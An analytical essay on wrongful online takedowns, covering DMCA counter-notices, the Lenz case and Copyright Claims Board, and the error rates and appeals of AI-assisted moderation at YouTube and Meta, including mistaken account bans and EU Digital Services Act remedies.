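In February 2007 Lenz posted a video of her two young children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy" in the family kitchen. Universal Music, which enforced Prince's copyrights, had an assistant in its legal department search YouTube for his songs every day. The assistant looked for videos in which the song was recognisable and either ran through much of the video or was its focus. Universal's guidelines did not mention fair use, according to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016). In a single notice, Universal listed Lenz's video with more than 200 others and declared a good-faith belief that the law did not authorise any of them.

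YouTube told Lenz about the removal on 5 June. She sent a counter-notice two days later, but Universal objected on the formal ground that she had not properly acknowledged making her statement under penalty of perjury. She then found a lawyer who would work for free and sent a second counter-notice on 27 June, 20 days after the first. YouTube restored the video in mid-July.

A counter-notice demands more of the user than a takedown notice demands of the sender:

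| | Takedown notice | Counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| Statement about the material | Good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, not sworn | Good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, sworn under penalty of perjury |
| Statement about the writer | Authority to act for the copyright owner, sworn | None |
| Contact details | Enough to reach the sender | Name, address and telephone number |
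| Court proceedings | No commitment | Consent to a US federal court's jurisdiction and to accepting the sender's legal papers |
| Result | Prompt removal | Restoration after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender sues |

In a counter-notice, the user swears only to a belief that the material was removed by mistake, so an honest error is not perjury. But the host passes the counter-notice to the person who sent the takedown notice, who then has the user's home address and their agreement to accept service of a lawsuit. Someone who has received a false notice from a stalker or an extortionist has good reason to hesitate before filing one.

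The waiting period also favours the sender. If the host follows the statute, a false notice keeps material offline for at least two weeks even if the user responds at once and the sender does nothing more. That may be all the sender needs if the material is about an election or a product launch.

### Why YouTube rejects most counter-notices

YouTube screens counter-notices before passing them on. It forwarded 21.4% of those it received about removals requested in the second half of 2023 and rejected 75.8%. The rest fell into other categories, such as videos it had already restored. According to the EFF, YouTube received about 150,000 counter-notices in 2017 and rejected two-thirds of them.

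YouTube says it rejects counter-notices that leave out something the law requires, such as the user's address, or that do not explain why the user has a right to the material. It gives the example of a user who wrote, "I gave credit to the copyright owner", but crediting the owner is not the same as having permission. If YouTube had forwarded that counter-notice, the user could have been sued and would probably have lost.

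A stronger argument for screening is that copyright owners rarely sue. Fewer than 1% of the counter-notices led to a lawsuit, and even among those that YouTube forwarded, fewer than about 5% did. If YouTube forwarded every counter-notice and owners still seldom sued, nearly every contested video would come back, including plain copies of films. Suing over one video usually costs far more than the video is worth, so the low number of lawsuits does not mean that the other removals were wrong.

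But YouTube asks for more than the statute does. Section 512 requires the user to swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, but not to give reasons. YouTube reports rejections for incomplete forms and for unconvincing explanations as a single figure, so outsiders can't tell how many of the rejected counter-notices met the legal requirements. YouTube turns away at least some users with a good case, as it did Shokin when she twice tried to restore her own recording.

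YouTube also holds the two sides to different standards. In the same six months, it granted 86% of the removal requests from its public webform. Those senders did not have to prove that they owned the work, but a user has to persuade YouTube's reviewers before it tells the sender about the objection. Some of the gap between 86% and 21% must come from users who misunderstand copyright, but the different standards would produce a gap even if both sides were equally well informed.

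Users filed counter-notices against 7.5% of webform removals. If YouTube forwarded those at its average rate, only about 16 in 1,000 webform removals led to a counter-notice that reached whoever had requested the removal.

### Lenz's lawsuit

Lenz sued Universal on 24 July 2007. She already had her video back, so the suit was about damages. Section 512(f) makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing liable for the resulting harm, including legal fees. It also applies to users who lie in a counter-notice. The EFF, which represented Lenz, describes Section 512(f) as one of the checks Congress added because it knew takedowns could remove lawful speech before a judge saw it.

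The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected Universal's argument that it had no duty to consider fair use because fair use merely excuses an infringement. Under the Copyright Act, a fair use "is not an infringement", so the law authorises it. A sender must therefore consider fair use before declaring a belief that the law does not authorise a video. The court knew of no earlier appeals court ruling on the question.

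The court then had to decide when a sender who gets fair use wrong is liable, and on this point its answer helped Universal. A takedown notice states what the sender believes. That statement is false only if the sender does not actually believe it, however unreasonable the belief may be. The standard treats four kinds of sender differently:

| What the sender did | Liable under section 512(f)? |
|---|---|
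| Knew that the use was lawful | Yes |
| Thought the use was very probably lawful and deliberately avoided finding out | Yes, through "wilful blindness" |
| Never considered fair use | Possibly, if the user can prove it |
| Considered fair use badly and sincerely reached the wrong answer | No |

Lenz's claim fell into the third row. The court let her go to trial on whether Universal had formed any belief about fair use, since the assistant who reviewed the video for Universal had considered only how prominent the song was. It did not let her argue wilful blindness, because she had no evidence that Universal had thought the video was probably lawful. Judge Milan Smith dissented in part and would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. He thought a sender makes a knowing misrepresentation if it knows it hasn't found out whether its statement is true.

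The ruling also let Lenz seek nominal damages, a token sum for someone who cannot prove a financial loss. This matters to ordinary users like Lenz, whose video carried no advertisements and so lost her no income when it was removed.

The court left open whether software can satisfy the duty to consider fair use. In its first opinion, in September 2015, the court accepted that computers could help with the analysis, according to a law firm's article on JD Supra. The amended opinion of March 2016 kept the duty but cut nearly two pages, according to the law firm Fish & Richardson, including the passage on computers. That cut removed the court's guidance on automated systems, which now send most takedown requests.

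Both sides asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and it refused. They settled in 2018 instead of going to trial. The terms are confidential, but Lenz said in a statement reported by Courthouse News that Universal's review process was now "much better" and that under it she probably would not have needed a lawyer. Plagiarism Today's *The Non-Legacy of the Dancing Baby Case* argues that the case changed nothing in practice for people who receive false notices. These accounts can both be true, because the long lawsuit gave Universal a reason to improve, while other senders had little to fear from the ruling.

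### What good faith has come to mean

A recent case in Massachusetts shows how little consideration may be enough. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, posted short excerpts from the local public access station's recordings of city government meetings. In September 2023 the station sent YouTube three notices about 15 of these excerpts. YouTube removed the videos and, under its three-strikes policy, disabled the channel days before a local election.

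The channel sued under section 512(f) and lost. The station's employee had read about fair use, watched a short YouTube video about it, and sorted the excerpts by whether he thought they might be fair use. He had not considered that the excerpts were fairly short or that the recordings were factual. According to EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026), there was also evidence that the station disliked the political use of its footage. The judge held that the law does not require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis".

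The EFF represents Channel 781 and plans to appeal, so its account of the evidence is not neutral. But the rule it describes follows closely from *Lenz*. The employee belongs in the fourth row of the table, and the more senders resemble him, the less section 512(f) deters wrongful takedowns. The EFF calls the result "virtually incoherent" because a sender must consider fair use but has no reason to learn what it is.

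There is a serious argument for the rule. Congress wrote "knowingly", which normally means that a careless mistake is not enough. Fair use depends on four factors that judges weigh differently. If every unreasonable judgement created liability, small copyright owners without lawyers might stop reporting real infringements. But a reasonableness standard would still allow for honest disagreement, because the law could distinguish between a debatable judgement and one that no informed person would make, as Channel 781 asked the court to do.

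Section 512(f) works better against people who lie about who they are or what they own. YouTube used it against Christopher Brady, who had demanded money from Minecraft creators, and Google used it against the T-shirt sellers. But both companies could trace false identities through their own account records. A blogger whose article disappears after a notice from an invented company has the same legal claim but no identifiable person to sue.

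### Why so few people object

Nearly every remedy starts with an objection from the user. Staff at online services told Urban and colleagues in interviews that they saw few counter-notices. Loren (2011), a law professor, had already blamed the services, arguing that most of them made the procedure hard to use.

Even experts can find the dispute process confusing. New York University's law school posted a video of a panel on how specialists compare songs in copyright cases, and Content ID flagged the music they had played. The EFF reports that the school's copyright experts were confident the use was lawful, but could not work out whether the school would lose its channel if its challenge failed. They held back, and the claims eventually disappeared without explanation. *The Last Line of Defense* (Johnson, 2022) points out that until 2019, rightsholders who made manual claims did not have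 to say which part of a video they were claiming, so teachers who used several clips in one video had to guess which one to defend.

Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, analysed 135 YouTube videos in which creators complained about copyright enforcement. The creators objected to the abuse of manual claiming tools nearly twice as often as to automated claims, although Content ID makes about 98% of all copyright claims. They described slow appeals, the risk to their privacy and unhelpful messages from YouTube. Many recommended leaving out material that might be claimed, cutting it after a claim or disguising it from the software. Almost none suggested leaving YouTube.

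These complaints are useful evidence of what goes wrong, but not of how often it happens. Everyone in the sample was willing to complain in public. At least 101 of the speakers were men and only 13 were women, so the study may miss the people most easily discouraged from complaining.

A survey by Jon Penney in 2019 did include people who would stay quiet. Penney gave 1,296 people hypothetical scenarios in which they, or a friend, received notice that a service had removed something they had posted after a complaint like those under the DMCA. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society summarises the answers:

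| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Would challenge a removal they thought was wrong | 34% |
| Less likely to share things they had made themselves | 72% |
| Less likely to speak or write about certain topics online | 75% |
| Less likely to keep using search engines in the same way | 59% |

Women and people who worried a lot about privacy were less willing to challenge a mistaken takedown. The procedure discloses the user's address, which may explain their reluctance.

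Nobody in the survey had lost anything, so the percentages don't reliably predict what people would do. A real removal might make people angrier than they expected, or the form might put them off once they saw it. Those who said they would be more careful in future might not be. The survey is better evidence of who is reluctant to object than of how many people would.

J. Nathan Matias and colleagues measured behaviour directly by following nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts that had received takedown notices recorded in the Lumen archive. The accounts posted 3.2% fewer tweets after a notice, a statistically significant drop but far smaller than Penney's survey answers would suggest. The study did not examine what the tweets contained, so it is unclear whether users stopped posting pirated clips, as Congress intended, or stopped posting criticism, which would be a loss.

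In a French government survey from 2020, by contrast, most blocked users had objected. A third of French internet users said that they had shared other people's audio or video on a platform, and 13% of those had had at least one upload blocked. Of the blocked users, 58% had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges had succeeded. Platforms had therefore reversed about 32% of these most recent blocks, compared with 0.35% of Content ID claims in 2025.

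The two figures cover different situations. Most Content ID claims leave the video up, while the French users had lost access to something they wanted to share, and people tend to remember the blocks that annoyed them. The French sample of blocked users is also small, at some 86 people out of 2,000, or about 4% of internet users. Still, the survey suggests that users are not passive by nature. Most of those who remembered a block had objected to it, though probably in many cases by clicking a button rather than by swearing a statement and consenting to a lawsuit.

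YouTube has tried to reduce users' fear of being sued. In 2015, according to the nonprofit New Media Rights, it offered to support selected users with strong fair use cases by providing up to $1 million towards legal fees and a list of experienced copyright lawyers. YouTube would keep the videos up in the United States, but not elsewhere. The offer could set useful examples, but it does little for the many users YouTube does not select.

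### Paying an outside reviewer

The Copyright Office reviewed section 512 in 2020 and concluded that the balance had tilted against copyright owners. It advised Congress to watch the effects of *Lenz* and clarify the law if necessary. The EFF (2020) stressed in its reply to a congressional committee that Congress had also meant the law to protect users, who could lose their material without court review or advance notice.

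Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a remedy that would reduce a platform's incentive to remove too much. In their experiment, a creator could pay a deposit to have an independent reviewer examine a removal. A creator who won got the deposit back, and the platform paid for the review. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society reports that the design discouraged platforms from removing everything, persuaded more creators to object, and significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

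The deposit discourages creators with weak cases from objecting. Suppose it is $20. A creator with a 90% chance of winning has an expected loss of $2, so objecting is worthwhile if getting the video back is worth more than $2.22 ($2 divided by 0.9). With a 10% chance, the expected loss is $18, and the video would have to be worth more than $180. YouTube's screening has the same aim, but with a deposit the creator judges whether the case is strong enough, and loses the money if that judgement is wrong.

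The fee would also give the host a financial reason to check notices. A host that wrongly removes a video worth $1 in advertising currently loses only that dollar. If it also had to pay $20 whenever a creator objected and won, and a third of wrongly targeted creators did so, each wrong removal would cost it nearly $7 more on average. That would be enough to justify a quick review of many doubtful notices.

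An experiment cannot reproduce everything at stake on a real platform, where a creator may depend on one channel and fear a copyright strike. The scheme also suits removals better than small losses of revenue. Few people would deposit $20 to recover the 70 cents that an average Content ID claim brings in. The platform also pays when the sender was at fault, so senders have no reason to be more careful unless the platform can recover the money from them.

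### The Copyright Claims Board

In 2020 Congress created the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal inside the Copyright Office that opened in June 2022. It hears claims of infringement and of misrepresentation in takedown notices, and can award up to $30,000. A claimant pays $40 to file and another $60 if the case goes ahead. By the end of 2025 people had filed 301 misrepresentation claims, one for every five infringement claims, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report* (2026).

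For a user in Lenz's position, a claim before the Board is much cheaper than a federal lawsuit, but contested cases on the standard track took an average of 607 days. The Board can't order a host to restore anything, and it can't hear a claim against a person outside the United States, which rules out suspects like the T-shirt sellers. The other side can opt out within 60 days of receiving the claim, and roughly a third of respondents have done so. Users who get past all this must still prove a knowing misrepresentation under section 512(f), as they would in federal court.

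The Copyright Claims Board has also given senders a new way to keep material offline. A counter-notice leads to restoration unless the sender goes to court, and filing an infringement claim with the Board, for which the sender pays $40, counts as going to court. Plagiarism Today's *How the Copyright Claims Board Counters DMCA Counternotices* points out that the user can't opt out until the Board has approved the claim and the sender has formally delivered it. That can take many months, sometimes close to a year, and the material stays offline in the meantime.

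Even a defective claim can cause a long delay, because the claimant gets two 30-day periods to correct it. The U.S. Copyright Office reports "an uptick" in plainly defective claims that seem intended only to prevent restoration. Some of these claims quote the host's message that the sender must take legal action.

A trade group for technology companies proposed that only claims the Board has approved should block restoration. Copyright owners replied that approval usually takes longer than the 10 to 14 business days allowed, so infringing material would go back online while they waited. The Office shares both concerns and has decided to monitor the problem. A narrower rule might satisfy both sides. A new claim could block restoration until the Board first ruled on it, and would stop blocking it if the Board found the claim defective. An owner who made an innocent mistake in the form would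 lose some protection, but Lenz lost 20 days because of the same kind of mistake.

In December 2026 the EFF renewed its criticism of the Board in *A New Tactic for Copyright Trolls Emerges* (Trendacosta, 2026), which calls it a "pseudo-court" and says the right to opt out protects people "in theory", since they can use it only if the instructions reach them. The Office's figures lend this some support. Of the Board's 43 final decisions by the end of 2025, 22 went against respondents who had not taken part. The proportion has hardly changed since early 2024, when Authors Alliance's *A Copyright Small Claims Update* (2024) counted about half of 18. The Office accepts that some of these people may not have received the papers properly, and that others might have thought from its name that the Copyright Claims Board was an insurance adjuster.

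The Office objects that default decisions amount to only about 1% of all claims filed, and that another 136 cases ended in a known settlement. The 1% figure is a weak reply to the EFF because most claims end before a default is possible. Of the cases that passed the opt-out stage, about 10% ended in default. The Office's better argument is that the Board must examine the evidence and consider fair use even when the respondent is absent, which federal courts generally do not do. The Office also found no significant abuse of the Board, but it published that finding in February, ten months before the EFF's warning.

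### Leaving the material up during the dispute

The American remedies all begin after the material has been removed, while European law tries to protect some of it beforehand. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they have made their best efforts to obtain licences and to block the works that rightsholders identify, which in practice usually means using filters. Under the same article, blocking must not stop lawful uploads such as quotations, reviews and parodies. Rightsholders must justify their requests, users must have a quick way to complain, and a person must review the decision. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the article against a challenge by Poland, but said that a filter that can't adequately tell lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression.

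No current filter can reliably recognise a parody, so Germany's 2021 law sets a test that software can apply. An upload is presumed lawful if it uses less than half of someone else's work and combines it with other content. It must also either take very little, such as 15 seconds of film or music, or carry the uploader's statement that the use is lawful. The platform must leave the upload online until it has decided any complaint from the rightsholder, and it must decide within a week. A trusted rightsholder can get the upload blocked sooner if a person has checked it and leaving it up would do serious commercial harm.

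Lenz's video is longer than 15 seconds, but it uses far less than half of the song and combines it with her own footage. If she had marked it as lawful, the German rule would have kept it online while Universal made its case. She could still have lost, because the presumption does not settle whether the use was legal.

The German rule protects only uploads that use less than half of a work, so it does less for other victims. A parody that plays most of the original recording doesn't qualify. Neither does a complete performance of a Beethoven sonata if a false claimant has registered the recording, or a news story if someone has copied it in full and backdated the copy. In the last two cases the user borrowed nothing, which is true of many of the worst abuses.

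Hallinan and colleagues cite research suggesting that copyright takedowns on YouTube increased after the EU directive. That total covers all kinds of video, so it could rise even if short clips were taken down less often. A better test of the German rule would compare how often platforms block clips just under and just over 15 seconds when the uploader has made no statement about them.

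## AI moderation on social platforms

Content ID compares an upload with a reference file. A social platform enforcing rules against hate speech, fraud or sexual content usually has nothing to compare a post with, so a person or a model has to judge what the post means. A slur can be part of an attack or of a victim's account of one. An offer of cheap trainers can have the same wording whether it is a clearance sale or a scam.

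Platforms still use matching where they can. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) describes how Facebook's software finds identical or near-identical copies of prohibited child exploitation and self-harm material. For new posts, platforms use classifiers, which are models that sort content into allowed and disallowed. A typical classifier gives each post a score, and the platform removes posts that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but removes more innocent posts.

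Older classifiers often misread satire and new slang. Large language models should handle both better because they can use more of a post's context. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). A model trained this way can also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

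Errors are harder to define in AI moderation than in copyright enforcement, where a licence or an expired copyright can prove a Content ID claim wrong. Because a lawful post can still break a platform's rules, a removal counts as wrong only if those rules did not justify it. Applying the rules often takes judgement, for example in deciding whether a joke is hateful, so the measured error rate depends on who reviews the removals.

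### When the reviewers went home in 2020

YouTube normally uses software to find suspicious videos and people to decide whether to remove them. In an ordinary quarter, its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. When the pandemic left it with far fewer reviewers, YouTube chose to remove many videos without human review rather than flag fewer. It explains in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it made this choice knowing some videos that broke no rules would also be removed.

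Between April and June 2020 YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). That was about twice as many as in the previous quarter. The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the numbers of appeals and reinstatements:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
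|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |

Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so uploaders still appealed just under 3% of removals. But reinstatements nearly quadrupled, rising from about 0.7% to 1.4% of removals. The reinstatement rate is better evidence of error than the success rate of Content ID disputes, because YouTube decided these appeals itself, whereas a dispute can succeed merely because the claimant missed a deadline.

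The overturn rate may still exaggerate the change. YouTube stopped giving strikes for most videos it removed without human review, so uploaders had less reason to appeal unless they felt sure of their case. But YouTube says it deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The 2020 figures therefore come from software with a lowered removal threshold and few people to check it, and YouTube could have made fewer mistakes with the same software by removing less. YouTube later brought back human moderators to vet videos, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube removed twice as many videos after switch to AI moderation*.

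After Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020, the number of posts it acted on for hate speech rose from 9.6 million in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second. Rosen credits the rise to better detection in several languages. But Facebook acted on fewer posts involving suicide and self-injury, where it relied heavily on human reviewers. It also couldn't always offer appeals, and the number of appeals on Instagram fell to zero.

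The EFF compared how many images Instagram removed under its rules on child nudity and sexual exploitation with how many it restored. In the first quarter, Instagram removed about a million and restored 16,200 after appeals. In the second quarter, it removed about half a million and restored ten. With the same error rate and the same access to appeals, it would have restored about 8,000. A low number of reversals can simply mean that users had no way to appeal.

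The EFF also compares how the two platforms handled alleged terrorist content. In the second quarter, Instagram restored 70 of about 380,000 posts, while Facebook restored 533,000 of 8.7 million, or 6%. The EFF attributes the gap to Facebook users still being able to appeal, but by its own figures, none of the 533,000 restorations followed an appeal. Facebook must have found those mistakes itself, perhaps by correcting a faulty rule that had removed many posts at once.

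### Meta's figures on its own mistakes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer enforcement mistakes. In December 2024 it had removed millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those actions may have been wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate, which excludes action against large-scale spam attacks.

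Meta's software continued to search for illegal content and severe violations, but for less severe violations Meta would rely more on users to report a post before it acted. By August 2025 the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

A platform can make fewer mistakes by removing less content, without its removals becoming more accurate. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that removals in some areas had fallen by as much as half by early 2025. If a platform goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 removals with 75, it has halved its mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong. The later 75% cut in mistakes is harder to explain this way, unless removals in the United States also fell by about three-quarters.

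In December 2025 Meta began publishing a more useful number, the percentage of removals that were correct, which it calls *precision*. Subtracting it from 100% gives the wrong-action share, a figure nobody outside YouTube can calculate for Content ID. The table combines the December 2024 estimate with figures from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

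| Period | Wrong removals, Facebook | Wrong removals, Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% (one estimate for Meta) | 10–20% (one estimate for Meta) |
| July–September 2025 | Under 10% | Under 13% |
| End of June 2026 | About 9% | About 8% |

Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Both figures can be true, because Meta removed less than 1% of all posts. Since people produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments a quarter, an error rate of even 0.01% would mean tens of millions of wrongful removals.

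Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by sampling content it has acted on and having people label each item again. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third breaks any tie. This is close to the random audit that copyright researchers have never been able to carry out on Content ID, although Meta samples only what it removed, and its own labelling process decides what counts as correct. The measure covers most but not all enforcement actions. The December 2024 estimate may have covered a different set of actions, so precision has probably improved since then, but by an uncertain amount.

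An average can also hide short failures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of wrongly removed posts during "a very brief period" in late 2025. Meta does not say how long the period lasted or how many posts were affected.

Reducing wrong removals would not be worthwhile if much more harmful content stayed up. Meta tracks harmful content with *prevalence*, an estimate of how much of what users see breaks its rules, and reports that it has stayed about the same in most areas. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to language models that caught content its older systems had missed. Some of the fall may come from a change in measurement, because Meta announced in March that its next reports would use AI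 to help measure prevalence. In earlier reports, Meta attributed several apparent increases to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples.

### Language models against human reviewers

In May 2025 Meta reported that language models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas". It was also using them to clear posts very unlikely to break the rules, so that reviewers could focus on harder cases (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026 it announced a much wider rollout. By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026).

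Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports large gains in some areas from the company's tests. Systems that looked for adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as people did, with an error rate over 60% lower. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. User reports of accounts impersonating celebrities and other prominent people fell by 80% after AI took on that work. The models also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

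In these areas a model has a lot of evidence to combine, whereas political satire offers fewer clues. One model, for example, recognised a fake sporting goods shop from the combination of a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. A busy reviewer could easily miss one of those signs.

Meta reports a smaller advantage across its policies, with its models making 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catching 10% more violations. Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts, ten of them wrongly. If "errors" means wrong removals, the models would remove about 108 posts, nearly nine of them wrongly, and the share of removals that were wrong would fall from 10% to about 8%. That would be an improvement, but many innocent people would still lose posts. If "errors" also includes violations that reviewers missed, wrong removals could have increased.

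Meta ran these tests on its own systems and has an interest in the result, since automation could save it billions of dollars a year, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Meta denies that it is automating to cut costs. Some employees say the rollout is too fast and has too little oversight. One insider says the models still remove or hide harmless posts, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. These accounts are consistent with the tests, because a model can make 13% fewer errors than people and still make many.

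In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, expects the change to improve moderation in neglected languages and reduce reviewers' exposure to horrific material. The Board also warns that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asks for independent oversight.

A company that automates both moderation and appeals could make fewer mistakes at first but correct fewer of them later, which an average error rate wouldn't show. If one reviewer wrongly removes 10% of the innocent posts they see, and a second reviewer makes independent mistakes at the same rate, only 1% of those posts stay down after appeal. If one model makes both decisions and repeats its mistakes, all 10% stay down. Human reviewers also make some of the same mistakes, so real human appeals are less effective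 than in the first example, but two copies of one model are likely to agree more often than two people.

### The Instagram and Facebook bans of 2025

Losing an account is worse than losing a post, because the user also loses contacts, photographs and sometimes a business. From the spring of 2025, many people complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often after accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* puts the number of complainants worldwide in the tens of thousands. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 people signed a petition.

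Neither number measures wrongful bans, since anyone can sign a petition and some complainants may have broken the rules. For comparison, Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If one in 20 of those removals was a mistake, that would be nearly 32,000 accounts.

A high share of mistakes would not be surprising here, because offenders are rare. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an offender, even a classifier that catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other accounts would flag more innocent people than offenders. Human review could correct much of this, but a platform under pressure to protect children has strong reasons to ban accounts before anyone reviews them, as YouTube's choice in 2020 suggests.

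The people who spoke to the BBC did not know what they had done wrong. Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas whose name the BBC changed, wondered whether software had mistaken her and a friend, also 21, for children in a photo of them in bikini tops. Her appeal was still unresolved when the BBC asked Meta about her case, and she got her account back about seven hours later. Yassmine Boussihmed, who had spent five years building a profile for her dress shop in Eindhoven, also got her accounts back after the BBC sent questions, but Instagram suspended her personal account again five minutes later.

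A former London teacher whom the BBC calls Ryan lost his Instagram account in May. He spent a month appealing, and in June a human moderator confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Meta banned him again hours after the BBC contacted the company about him. Ryan's case suggests that human review can't be relied on to correct mistaken bans, since the moderator who checked his ban apparently repeated the original mistake.

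Meta has not said what caused the bans. In June 2025 it admitted that a "technical error" had affected some Facebook Groups, but it denied any wider problem and did not comment on the individual bans (IBTimes UK, *Facebook Bug Causes Mass Bans Affecting Users and Groups Alike*, 2025). Many users blamed AI. Another possible cause is a July rule change, described in Schneider's *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (2025). The new rules let Meta disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content, while the earlier text mentioned only restrictions. The change came too late to explain the bans of April and May, but it may have added to the later ones.

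Complaints continued in 2026, and by July the number of signatures had passed 60,000, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal, had lost accounts with nearly a million followers over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal after a week and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Meta restored them only after *The New York Times* intervened.

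Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. The appeals process failed these users whichever tool had banned them, but if Meta is right, their cases are not evidence against language models. In March Meta had promised that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but many users complain that no person looked at theirs.

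In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about an account ban. It agreed with Meta that a user who had posted threats against a journalist should lose the account, but *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) criticizes the wider system. The Board received more than 750 eligible comments, many from people who said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child exploitation material. It found that one of Meta's pages sets a 30-day restriction after five strikes, while another page sets it after ten. Instagram had no temporary suspension for breaking the rules, so after a ban on live broadcasting, the only further penalty before permanent loss of the account was another such ban.

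The Board called for detailed reasons, written appeals and human review of borderline cases. It can't yet hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell credits Meta with launching an AI assistant that helps users understand why the company removed their content and how to appeal. Such an assistant could help with unexplained bans, but it also gives attackers a new target. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts.

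Even a quick correction can come too late. On 17 October 2026 Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually heavy posting, then said that its security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts. Two days before the suspension, Brazil's electoral court had intervened after President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts. Meta told the court, according to Wallace, that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, but ordinary users have no such guarantee.

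### Remedies under the Digital Services Act

Section 512 covers only copyright, so it gives no help to someone whom Meta bans for alleged fraud. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, covers both illegal content and breaches of a platform's own rules. It differs from the American procedure at almost every step:

| | Section 512 | Digital Services Act |
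|---|---|---|
| What the user learns | That the host has removed the material | The facts and the rule behind the decision, and whether the platform used automation |
| First objection | A sworn counter-notice, which goes to the sender | A free complaint to the platform, for at least six months after the decision |
| Who decides | Nobody, unless the sender goes to court | The platform, which may not rely on automation alone |
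| Next step | A lawsuit | An independent dispute body or a court |
| Repeated false notices | The victim can sue over a knowing misrepresentation | The platform must warn the sender, then stop processing their notices for a time |

A user in the EU can appeal without giving a home address to whoever reported the post or agreeing to a lawsuit. But Boussihmed and Hanson both live in the EU, and Boussihmed recovered her accounts only after a journalist intervened. These rights are of little use to someone who receives a vague explanation and doesn't know that an outside body exists.

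Eleven such bodies now hear disputes, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. Their decisions do not bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, about two-thirds of its total since opening in November 2024. Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision about three-quarters of the time, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

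That rate excludes disputes in which the Centre never saw the content. When a user wins one of those by default, the platform failed to cooperate, but its original decision may have been right. The 67% success rate for Content ID disputes in 2025 includes lapsed claims, so it mixes bad decisions with failures to respond. Three-quarters is therefore a better measure of bad decisions, though it covers only people who cared enough to bring a dispute. That makes it compatible with Meta's estimate that about 9% of its removals from Facebook are wrong.

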